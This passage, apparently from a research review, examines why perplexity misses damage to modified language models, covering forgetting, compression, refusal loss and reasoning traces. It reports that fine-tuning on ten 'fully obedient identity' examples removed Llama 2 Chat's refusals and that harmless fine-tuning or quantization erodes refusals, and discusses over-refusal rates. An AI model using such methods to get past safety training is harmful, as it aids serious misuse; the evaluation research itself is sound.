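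The response can be a reference answer or, by default in the study, one that the original assistant wrote. The choice also affects loss, which can fall on a reference answer because the modified model has moved closer to its writer's style. The expected rise in loss on text sampled from the original assistant can't be negative, because it equals the KL divergence.

The template also affects the probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that applying it made the tuned models somewhat more accurate but even more overconfident. They also showed the models an answer and asked whether it was correct. On average, the models gave "true" a probability 0.16 higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's. A before-and-after comparison of an assistant therefore has to keep the template, roles, tokenizer, text and context window fixed.

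### What pruning takes first

Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, compared the decline of several abilities in one assistant. They pruned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at ratios from 0.1 to 0.7 by removing whole attention heads and channels in the feed-forward layers, which makes a model smaller without special software. To choose what to remove, they estimated how much the loss on a small sample of text would change if a weight w became zero:

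> importance of w ≈ | (∂L/∂w) · w |

They added up these estimates for each head or channel and removed the lowest-scoring ones in each layer.

Instruction-following declined first. At a ratio of 0.3, the model's IFEval score had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41. The model had also largely lost its ability to produce structured output, as measured by JSONSchemaBench, which requires it to write data in a prescribed format that other software can read. Knowledge and reasoning declined roughly in a straight line, and more than half of the original accuracy remained at a ratio of 0.5. Language modelling, measured by perplexity on two collections of text and by a grammar test, declined last.

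Salim and colleagues conclude that perplexity is not a reliable measure of quality for compressed models. More specifically, their results show that perplexity rises noticeably only after accuracy has already fallen. The pruning method may be part of the reason. It keeps the weights that matter most for the loss, so we would expect it to damage predictions of ordinary text less than an ability that the loss barely reflects. Accuracy and perplexity also have no common scale, so the exact order in which they worsen depends partly on how one compares them.

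The order also depends on the text used to choose what to remove. In a larger series of runs, the researchers used either book passages or school mathematics problems for this. The table gives the scores, in percent, before any retraining.

| Text used for pruning | Pruning ratio | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Instruction-following (IFEval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0 | 72.3 | 76.4 |
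| Books | 0.1 | 18.7 | 70.2 |
| Books | 0.3 | 4.2 | 53.2 |
| Books | 0.5 | 1.5 | 28.1 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.1 | 70.8 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.3 | 50.6 | 54.6 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.5 | 19.6 | 30.9 |

With book text, mathematics collapsed at the lightest pruning, while instruction-following lost only 6 points, so instruction-following isn't always the first ability to be lost. It declined by about the same amount with either text the researchers used.

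A wrong answer to a mathematics problem can come from bad reasoning or from a failure to answer properly. To separate the two, the researchers flagged a response as degenerate if it compressed too well, which indicates repetition, or if one three-word sequence made up more than half of it. In one example, the original model worked out a person's age in three short steps. The half-pruned model added a long row of threes and fives, gave 9 as the result, and then repeated itself. Across the pruned models, degenerate responses rose from 0.3 percent of all mathematics answers to 27 percent at a pruning ratio of 0.5. On IFEval, they reached 50 to 70 percent.

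The researchers take this as evidence that much of the apparent loss in mathematics was a failure to respond coherently. But at a ratio of 0.5, degenerate responses made up only about 30 percent of the failures on mathematics, and the rest were wrong but coherent. The detector checks only for repetition, so it may have missed fluent replies that ignored the question. Still, the count doesn't support attributing most of the decline to the form of the answers.

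Salim and colleagues then retrained the pruned models on about 1.5 million tokens. Each pruned model wrote answers and learned to match the probabilities that a larger assistant, Gemma 3 12B, gave to the tokens in those answers. Training on general instructions helped most, raising the average score by 0.010, compared with 0.009 for a mixture and 0.005 for mathematics problems alone. Most of the gain was in instruction-following. This fits the researchers' explanation that pruning had damaged the models' ability to respond to requests, and that practice with requests repaired it.

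That repair was partial and depended on the data used in the earlier pruning. In the model pruned by half using mathematics problems, instruction data raised the IFEval score from 30.9 to 40.3 percent, still far below the original 76.4. In the model pruned by half using books, the score stayed at 28.1. All the pruned models belong to the Llama 3 family and have at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each version only once.

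*Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) helps explain why an assistant may be more vulnerable than a base model. The study removed neurons from the feed-forward layers of a base Llama 3.2 model and of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With moderate pruning, the base model's IFEval score rose by 3.3 points and the assistant's fell by 22.7 points, leaving both at about 13.7 percent. The pruning seems to have removed what instruction tuning had added and left the base model's weak ability to follow instructions intact. A perplexity test on ordinary text would be poorly suited to detecting such a loss, because it mostly measures what the model could do before the tuning.

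### Lower loss and more forgetting

Loss on ordinary text is an unreliable measure of what an assistant retains, because training the assistant to keep that loss low does not always prevent forgetting. In Marek and colleagues' Verilog experiment, penalising the ordinary loss on substitute pretraining text made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct forget more, while penalising KL divergence on the same text almost eliminated the forgetting.

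The KL penalty keeps the model close to its original predictions, while the ordinary loss on somebody else's text moves it toward that text. At the start of fine-tuning the KL penalty is zero, its lowest possible value, so it has no effect until the model's predictions change. The ordinary loss is not at its lowest value, so it changes the model from the first step. Suppose the assistant gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while in the substitute text each follows half of the time. The expected loss is 0.780. If the model moves to 0.5 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.693, an apparent improvement, but the KL divergence from the original rises from zero to 0.082. The model now matches the substitute text better, but it has moved away from its original predictions, which the ordinary loss does not penalize.

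Text the assistant wrote itself avoids this conflict, and the KL penalty worked as well on it as on the substitute. On such text, the ordinary loss is equivalent to the KL penalty on average but noisier. The noise arises because the ordinary loss treats each sampled word as the only right answer, while the KL penalty uses the original model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

The experiment therefore weakens the case that a low loss indicates retention. Marek and colleagues report benchmark accuracy for these runs, not loss on the substitute text. But the version trained on such text would presumably have had a low loss on more of it, and that version forgot the most. The benchmarks (MMLU and two tests of science and common sense) cover only knowledge and reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the KL penalty also preserved how the assistant follows instructions.

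KL divergence isn't a dependable measure of harm in assistants either. *RL's Razor* presents it as a predictor of forgetting, but *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and the drop on other tasks, across several models and training methods. *Retaining by Doing* also compared fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the model's own responses with fine-tuning it on responses from elsewhere. On one dataset, training on its own responses led to a smaller divergence (52 against 61) and much less forgetting (a drop of 6.9 percent against 26.2). On another, it again led to a smaller divergence (39 against 48) but to more forgetting (34.6 percent against 28.9).

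### Forgetting as a change in behaviour

Knowledge tests cover only part of what users need from an assistant. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, count as forgetting any systematic change that harms a model's abilities, habits or reliability, and they sort these into three groups:

- **CAN** covers what the model can do with an ideal prompt. It includes knowledge, reasoning, use of supplied text, and whether performance survives rewording or a change of language.
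- **WILL** covers what the model does by default, such as whether it attempts a task, how much of the relevant material it includes, and how long and how heavily formatted its answers are.
- **HOW** covers how reliably the model carries out a request. Examples are following instructions, keeping to a format, using tools, remembering commitments over several turns and citing sources correctly.

The evaluation uses about 30 existing benchmarks, cut down to 14,500 examples in total. Programs score some of them, and a judge model scores qualities such as coverage. All results are percentage changes from the same assistant's score before the new training.

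The researchers applied it to seven assistants from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each on legal or medical material in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 requests with responses, half from the specialist field; preference training on 126,000 examples, 40 percent of them specialist; and fine-tuning followed by preference training.

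Fine-tuning caused the most forgetting in all three groups. Preference training alone changed the models less, and when applied after fine-tuning, it restored some of what they had lost. The table shows how four kinds of behaviour changed after fine-tuning on legal data, averaged over the models in each family.

| Behaviour | Qwen (%) | Llama (%) | Gemma (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant material covered | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
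| Length of answers | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of formatting such as lists and tables | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |
| Following instructions | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |

After preference training, the Llama models' deficit in following instructions shrank from 13.5 to 1.7 percent, and their coverage rose to 4.8 percent above the original level. The two kinds of training used different data, which could partly explain their different effects. But the researchers saw similar trends when they replaced the legal material with a general collection of instructions and preferences, so specialist text alone doesn't explain the difference.

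A model could change little on standard tests and much more elsewhere. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4 percent higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7 percent higher on IFEval, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4 percent. Multilingual ability was also the weakest point across the CAN group, with losses of up to 29.4 percent in the Llama family after fine-tuning. Larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones.

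CapTrack has no perplexity test, so it doesn't show how perplexity would have changed in these models. Its scores also share some of perplexity's ambiguity, since CapTrack stresses that a change isn't always harmful. A lawyer, for example, may prefer an answer that is a third shorter and has no bullet points. But with separate scores, a developer can accept the shorter answers and still object to the missing material, whereas a single loss figure combines the two.

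Two common ways to limit forgetting are averaging the original and fine-tuned weights and training with LoRA. Both reduced forgetting across nearly all abilities, but neither particularly protected the most vulnerable ones. Both also reduced the models' gains on legal tasks.

### Apparent forgetting

A test can also suggest that an assistant has lost knowledge it still has. The usual check is to give the model a little training that could restore access to the knowledge but couldn't teach it again.

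Zhang, Cao and colleagues tried this with instruction tuning in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for ten passes over a set of instructions. After each pass, they briefly trained a copy of the model on web text like that used in pretraining. They chose about 40,000 passages that the original model already predicted well, so that the copy would readjust to ordinary text without learning much from it.

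Perplexity on ordinary text rose steadily during instruction tuning. The restoring step returned it to about the base model's level in every copy, however high it had been, but did not always restore accuracy on MMLU and ARC, a set of science questions. In the early copies of the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy returned to the base model's level or exceeded it, so the earlier drop had been apparent forgetting. In copies from about the fourth pass on, accuracy stayed below that level. In the larger model, this lasting loss began after about two passes.

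Perplexity was misleading in both the early and the late copies. The early copies had higher perplexity even though they still had the knowledge, while the late ones had lost some knowledge even though their perplexity was back to normal. The second finding is more worrying for a tester, because a return to normal perplexity looks like proof of recovery. The differences in accuracy were small, though, with all the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU scores between about 41 and 47 percent. The perplexities were also low, at roughly 2.5 to 5, and text this easy to predict probably contains few facts that a model has to recall from memory.

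In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed a cleaner test. They wrote biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer, and pretrained a new model on 100,000 of them. They then trained it to answer questions about those people, and after that about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its training data. Within the first 150 steps of this final stage, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

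To find out whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers took copies of it from different points in training, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The two halves shared no answers, so a model could not relearn the facts in the second half from the first. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100 percent, and those from the end of training scored 96 percent. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and describe performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task.

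Loss on the old questions rose sharply during the same 150 steps, which would have wrongly suggested that the model had lost the facts, when almost all of them were intact. A tester can only learn this from the recovery test, which requires some of the old training data. The researchers also found that freezing the lowest layers of the network prevented part of the drop without such data. Accuracy on the old questions after training was then 44 percent instead of 11.

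A similar pattern appeared in a released assistant, Llama 2 7B Chat. It resisted 100 percent of harmful requests before it was trained on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, and none afterward. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the rate back to about 99 percent. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model to refuse from scratch, so it had probably retained most of that ability.

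A later paper, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), explains how facts can disappear from a model's answers and return. In its experiments, a model learned invented biographies, then new ones whose answers came from a different group. Learning the new facts moved the model's internal states for all facts in the same direction, which favoured the new group of answers. Suppose that, for an old fact, the model gives the right city a score of 6, another old city 4, and a city from the new group 3. If training adds 4 to every city in the new group, the new city scores highest, with 7. The right city still scores above the other old city, so the model has retained the fact even though it now answers wrongly.

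In these experiments, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts one by one, and then slowly declined. The training included no old facts, so the recovery could only come from knowledge that had survived. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline came from changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and do lasting damage. A single accuracy measurement at any of these points would not have shown whether the missing facts were still stored but not recalled, or lost.

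The researchers then trained OLMo 2 1B, a released model, on new facts and tracked real facts it already knew. When the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered, as before. Recall never recovered by itself when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, probably because a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift remains useful and training never reverses it. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

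A shared shift explains much less of the rise in loss on ordinary text. Yang's correction for word bias removed less than 10 percent of the rise in tuned models, and a similar test by Han and colleagues on base models also recovered little. These measurements average over every kind of token, whereas recall of a fact depends on which answer ranks first. A modest shift can therefore hide a fact completely, and undoing the shift can bring it back. Palit and colleagues studied only one released model, and their method for restoring facts also lowered its recall of the new facts.

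## Refusals after fine-tuning and compression

Developers train assistants to refuse requests for help with serious harm and to answer everything else. Fine-tuning or compression can make an assistant start complying with harmful requests or declining harmless ones (over-refusal). Perplexity is badly suited to detecting either change because it averages over every token in a text, while a refusal often depends on the first few tokens of a reply.

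### How an average hides lost refusals

Suppose a test text of one million tokens contains 100 places where an assistant begins a refusal. Before a modification, the model gives the opening token a probability of 95 percent at each of them. Afterwards it gives 1 percent, so the loss at each place rises by log(0.95/0.01), or 4.55 nats. If nothing else changes and perplexity was 6.000 before, then

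> rise in loss = 100 · 4.55 / 1,000,000 = 0.000455

> perplexity after = 6.000 · exp(0.000455) = 6.003

The model used to begin a refusal at nearly all of these places and now almost never does, but perplexity has risen by less than 0.05 percent. The light quantization of Llama 3 8B on the llama.cpp page raised the loss by nearly eight times as much. Perplexity is usually measured on encyclopedia text, which contains no such places, so the measurement would not show even this small rise.

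Perplexity can barely change when a model stops refusing, even if the test text consists only of refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a 325-token refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat. In a reply of that length, an extra 4.55 nats of loss on the first token raises the average loss by 0.014 nats and perplexity by 1.4 percent. The other 324 tokens stay easy to predict because the tester supplies the opening that the model would no longer write. To detect the change, the tester has to score the opening tokens separately or let the model write its own reply.

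### Safety training and the first few tokens

The example simplifies by putting the whole change on one token, but safety training does act mainly on the start of a reply. Qi and colleagues gave two assistants 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7 percent with "I am unable". The researchers also calculated the KL divergence between each assistant and its base model at every position in harmful answers to the same instructions. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

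The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the instructions on its own, but to 2.1 percent when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the model start one.

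The researchers attribute this to the usual training, which only requires the model to open with a refusal. People who write example replies have no reason to write one that starts by helping with something harmful and then refuses. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for its own replies, and once its replies to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, training has little effect on what would follow a different opening.

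Other training can suppress unsafe text further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a version that presents the examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the measured suppression averaged 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with the standard one.

### Refusals lost through harmless fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that an assistant can lose refusals when a developer fine-tunes it on harmless data. The study trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on popular instruction datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general requests with responses, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains requests about images. GPT-4 then judged the models' replies to harmful instructions.

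| Model | Training data | Harmful replies before (%) | Harmful replies after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Each model's starting rate varies slightly because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset. The fine-tuned models remained capable on harmless tasks, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the problem. Mixing 250 to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8 percent to about 20 percent, still almost four times its starting rate.

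Newer assistants show the same weakness. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on four harmless datasets in turn (Dolly, GSM8K school mathematics, MedMCQA medical questions and SQuAD reading comprehension). Before this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 2.1 percent of the harmful requests in the standard AdvBench collection, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 3.2 percent. Their rates averaged 36.7 and 44.2 percent over the four stages, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 16.6 percent. The rates varied widely from stage to stage, with standard deviations of 13.6 points for Qwen2.5 and 22.5 for Llama, so the averages are poor estimates of each model's final rate.

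Bach and colleagues also tried leaving out the examples that would have changed the model's weights most. Many of these had very short answers, unlike the assistant's usual wordy ones. Qwen2.5 then complied with an average of 10.2 percent of harmful requests instead of 36.7 percent. The two versions scored almost the same on general benchmarks such as HellaSwag (79.9 against 79.2 percent) and BoolQ (86.3 against 86.4 percent).

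The examples with the strongest push also moved the models' predictions back towards those of their base versions. Instruction tuning usually raises perplexity on web text, so an assistant that drifts back towards its base model could lose refusals while its perplexity falls. The study didn't measure perplexity, so this is a conjecture.

A penalty on KL divergence from the original assistant gave little protection. With the penalty, average compliance was 33.5 percent for Qwen2.5 and 43.6 percent for Llama, close to the rates without it. In Marek and colleagues' Verilog experiment, a similar penalty almost eliminated the loss of knowledge. One possible reason for the difference is that the penalty, if it covers only harmless training examples, never covers a context in which the model should refuse.

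Fine-tuning on mathematics alone can also weaken refusals. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of math problems, made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B substantially less safe, though training on harmful data reduced safety more.

### Scoring refusal and over-refusal

Some lost refusals are improvements. Bach and colleagues put Dolly first in their sequence because it reduces excessive refusals. A tester therefore needs two refusal rates, one for harmful requests and one for harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. An assistant that starts refusing harmless requests it used to answer has become less useful to its users, just as it would if it had forgotten a fact. CapTrack likewise counts attempting a task among the behaviours a model should keep.

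*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) shows that a single refusal rate can be misleading. The study removed whole layers from models in four families and then retrained them. The original Qwen model refused 97 percent of unsafe prompts but also 51 percent of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety examples restored both behaviors. A different retraining plan, which used no safety examples, produced a model that refused only 6 percent of harmless prompts, the lowest rate of the three, but also only 50 percent of unsafe ones.

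The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search the reply for phrases such as "I cannot". *What Breaks and What Comes Back* checked its phrase matcher against human labels on 240 replies. The matcher agreed with the labels on 92 percent of the replies but missed 12 percent of the refusals.

Phrase matching also misses replies that are safe but contain no refusal phrase. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored 91,090 replies to harmful prompts both for refusal phrases and with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 replies, and 92 percent of those contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe by Llama Guard. Such a reply might, for example, change the subject or make no sense. To exclude nonsense, the study counts a refusal as coherent only if its perplexity under the original model is below 50. Perplexity is useful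 for this because the aim is to check whether the text reads like normal language.

Many studies use another language model to judge responses, and the judge's reliability depends on whether it is scoring over-refusal or harmful compliance. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the over-refusal rates measured by two judges correlated at 0.990, but the harmful-compliance rates they measured correlated at only 0.356. It is easier to tell that a model has declined a harmless question than to decide whether a vague or partial answer to a harmful one counts as help.

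The choice of judge can affect the measured result more than the modification does. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that the uncompressed Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7 percent of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench according to one judge, and 35.9 percent in a separate run with SORRY-Bench's own judge. The two runs didn't use exactly the same prompts, but the researchers attribute the difference to the judges. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to use the same judge on both models. It can still be wrong if the modification changes the style of the replies in a way that leads the judge to misclassify them.

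Over-refusal scores also depend on the prompts. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones that use similar words, while OR-Bench uses requests whose intent is ambiguous. Several models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* refused far more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench, so a model that looks well balanced on OR-Bench may look overcautious on XSTest. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies the effect of compressing the intermediate results a model stores while it writes. It tests for both compliance with harmful requests and over-refusal, using 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 450 prompts from XSTest.

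All of these scores concern what a model writes. In an agent, a failed refusal can also lead to harmful actions.

### Early evidence from compressed models

*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), an early study of safety under compression, shows how badly an automatic score can go wrong. It covers Llama 2 and its instruction-tuned relative Tülu 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, after four kinds of pruning and three kinds of quantization. The tests measured toxic text and social bias rather than refusals.

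At 50 percent pruning, perplexity rose sharply, but the measured toxicity of the text fell, almost to zero for magnitude pruning. Toxicity fell because the output was no longer proper English, and the classifiers rated the nonsense as harmless. The lower toxicity score was therefore misleading, while the rise in perplexity correctly reflected the damage to the model.

As pruning increased, the models answered fewer questions correctly, while their preference for choosing stereotyped answers stayed the same or grew, except under magnitude pruning. Quantization mostly preserved the models' toxicity, bias and performance at the levels tested.

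### UniComp

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, made a much broader comparison, with seven compression techniques and more than 40 datasets. The techniques were two kinds of pruning (Wanda and SparseGPT), three kinds of quantization (AWQ, GPTQ and SmoothQuant) and two kinds of distillation (Minitron and Low-Rank Clone). Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the original. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and produced 17 compressed models.

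The framework covers performance, reliability and efficiency. Performance includes knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, and multilingual and cultural ability. Reliability includes truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. Performance and reliability scores are percentages of the original model's scores.

Compressed models retained knowledge better than other abilities. After Wanda removed half of its weights, Llama kept 83.7 percent of its score on knowledge tests but only 40.2 percent on reasoning. Using reasoning problems instead of web text to choose which weights to remove improved the pruned models. With SparseGPT, this raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.9 to 55.0 percent. Quantization offered the best balance of quality and compression time. Four-bit versions of Llama took less than 17 minutes to make, while the researchers estimate that Minitron's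 distillation took at least 120 hours.

Across the 17 models, retained performance did not indicate retained safety, fairness or privacy. Performance had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90 with truthfulness, robustness and ethics, but its correlations with safety (−0.04), fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not statistically significant.

The AWQ version of Llama kept 99.8 percent of its knowledge score but only 67.5 percent of its fairness score. One Minitron model kept 92.3 percent of its knowledge score and 62.0 percent of its privacy score. The correlations for fairness and privacy are weaker evidence, because with only 17 models a correlation has to reach about 0.49 to be significant, so a moderate link could easily have been missed.

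The safety score combines three tests. They measure how often the model refuses directly harmful requests, how well it resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its refusals), and how well it handles the harmless prompts in XSTest, where a higher score is better. The table shows Llama's results.

| Version | Knowledge kept (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) | Jailbreaks resisted (%) | XSTest (%) | Combined safety kept (%) |
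| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | – | 87.0 | 87.0 | 57.0 | – |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 88.7 | 37.0 | 62.0 | 84.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8 | 87.1 | 77.9 | 59.5 | 98.0 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97.2 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 56.5 | 101.9 |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 85.5 | 80.1 | 87.1 | 63.0 | 100.9 |
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 83.7 | 77.9 | 91.0 | 61.5 | 100.7 |
| Wanda, two of every four weights | 61.1 | 59.5 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 95.7 |
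| Minitron-Width | 95.1 | 35.6 | 87.9 | 63.0 | 84.2 |

The combined safety score can hide a serious drop in refusals of harmful requests because it averages them with answers to harmless ones. A model that refuses less of everything does worse on harmful requests and better on harmless ones, so the two changes offset each other in the average. When Wanda removed two of every four weights, the share of harmful requests that Llama refused fell from 87.0 to 59.5 percent, but the combined score fell by only 4.3 percent.

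The jailbreak test is also unreliable. When von Rad and colleagues checked their classifier by hand, it was right on only 8 of 13 jailbreak replies. It misclassified replies in unusual formats, such as a refusal with symbols in place of letters, and the researchers advise caution with the absolute rates. In addition, three compressed versions of Llama all resisted exactly 90.97 percent of jailbreaks, and three versions of Qwen all resisted exactly 35.00 percent, which is unlikely if each version was measured separately.

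The lack of correlation between performance and safety depends heavily on how these tests are combined. If the 17 models are ranked only by how much they still refuse directly harmful requests, relative to the originals, the correlation with performance is about 0.83, so models that kept more of their abilities generally kept more of these refusals too. But the size of the loss was hard to predict. Minitron-Width kept 95.1 percent of its knowledge but refused 35.6 percent of harmful requests, compared with 87.0 percent for the original model. Its distillation used about 200 billion tokens, so that training may be the cause, rather than the smaller size.

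Across four of the compressed Llama versions, the share of harmful requests refused fell as perplexity rose. Perplexity on Wikipedia text went from 5.61 to 5.75 with GPTQ, 6.14 with AWQ, 7.73 with SparseGPT and 8.61 with Wanda. (The paper lists these perplexities under "Base", so they may come from a different version of the model.) But if GPTQ's drop on jailbreaks from 87 to 37 percent is real, perplexity did not detect it, since it rose by only 2.5 percent.

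### When quantization weakens refusals and when it does not

Quantization methods are not specifically designed to protect refusals. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes earlier work in which quantized assistants went back to unsafe behaviour while their perplexity stayed low. It points out that these methods match the original model's internal outputs, which does not show when safety behaviour disappears.

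*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 45 compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, looking for versions that kept their quality but refused fewer harmful requests. It measured quality by the coherence of the models' text and its similarity to reference answers, not by perplexity. In nine versions, quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Seven of these nine were among the eleven versions compressed with 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ. In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity score rose by 8.5 points while the refusal rate fell by 68 points.

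A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 91.1 percent of the refusal items, and using its labels did not change the category of any of these cases. The exact sizes of the changes in refusal rate are less certain. For one version of Mistral 7B, phrase matching and the judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Versions that lost more refusals tended to begin the remaining ones in more varied ways, which a phrase matcher could easily miss. The largest change the judge found in any AWQ or GPTQ version was 57 points.

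The same study found that milder quantization barely changed how often models refused. In the llama.cpp formats with about 5, 6 and 8 bits per weight, the refusal rate, as scored by the judge, changed by no more than 3 points in any model. In UniComp, quantized Llama models refused 87 to 89 percent of directly harmful requests, and the original refused 87 percent.

Refusals can become slightly stronger after compression. Agnihotri and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7 percent of unsafe requests before compression, 13.3 percent after 8-bit quantization and 11.0 percent after 4-bit AWQ. With a simpler 4-bit method, the rate was 19.0 percent. Each test used 300 prompts, so changes of this size could be due to chance, but there is no sign that 8-bit quantization or AWQ weakened the model's refusals. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also notes that compression does not always affect refusals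 in the same direction.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did much worse under the simpler 4-bit method. Its measured compliance with harmful requests rose from 56.7 to 77.6 percent, but 42 percent of its replies were so repetitive that the researchers classed them as incoherent. Part of the change was a failure to write coherent replies, which may have made the model look more willing to help. In *Beyond Perplexity*, by contrast, broken text made models look safer than they were.

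## Reasoning models and their traces

A reasoning model often writes thousands of tokens before it answers, so a modification can damage it in more ways than it can damage an ordinary assistant. After modification, the model should still reach right answers by sound steps and notice and correct its own mistakes. Its trace, the reasoning text it writes before answering, should not grow much longer, because every token takes time and costs money. The trace should also reflect how the model reached its answer, because developers read traces, or have other models read them, to check what a model is doing. Perplexity on ordinary text does not directly measure any of these properties.

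### How an early slip spreads

Suppose a model must calculate the price of 17 boxes of 6 pens plus 8 loose pens, at 2 dollars a pen. The tester has a correct trace from the original model. The modified model, working by itself, makes one mistake.

| Step | Trace the tester supplies | Trace the modified model writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17 × 6 = 102 | 17 × 6 = 112 |
| 2 | 102 + 8 = 110 | 112 + 8 = 120 |
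| 3 | 110 × 2 = 220 | 120 × 2 = 240 |

The modified model gets the first step wrong, then does every later step correctly from that wrong number. When the tester scores the supplied trace, the context contains 102 regardless of what the modified model would have written, so it predicts 110 and 220 as easily as the original did. Only the token "102" shows the damage, and it barely affects the average in a trace of thousands of tokens.

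A reasoning model might still check the multiplication and start again, but the supplied trace contains no mistake for it to find.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, worked out how far such errors can build up. If ε is the average error per token on supplied text and T is the length of the text a model writes, then

> T · ε ≤ total error ≤ T² · ε

The total is lowest when a slip has no effect on later tokens and highest when each slip spoils everything after it. With an ε of 0.001 and 1,000 tokens, it can be anywhere from 1 to 1,000. Perplexity depends on ε alone, so two models with the same perplexity can be at opposite ends of this range.

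The researchers tested this on the smallest GPT-2, which continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages for up to 512 tokens. A fine-tuned GPT-2 stood in for a perfect model. The total error grew almost with the square of the length. The logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on supplied text, but only 0.40 with the error per token on text the model wrote. The first correlation is so high because the two quantities differ only by a constant. The error also depended on the rule for picking tokens, which does not affect perplexity. Always taking the most probable token produced 61 percent more error than if errors had not accumulated, while a fairly random rule produced 25 percent more.

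Not everyone finds that errors keep growing. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared how well models continued real openings and openings they had generated themselves. The models did somewhat worse with their own openings, but the effect was limited and did not seem to increase as the text went on.

Both studies concern open-ended writing, in which a slip rarely makes the rest wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task in which it does. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

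> H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Doubling a small error rate per step therefore roughly halves the number of steps.

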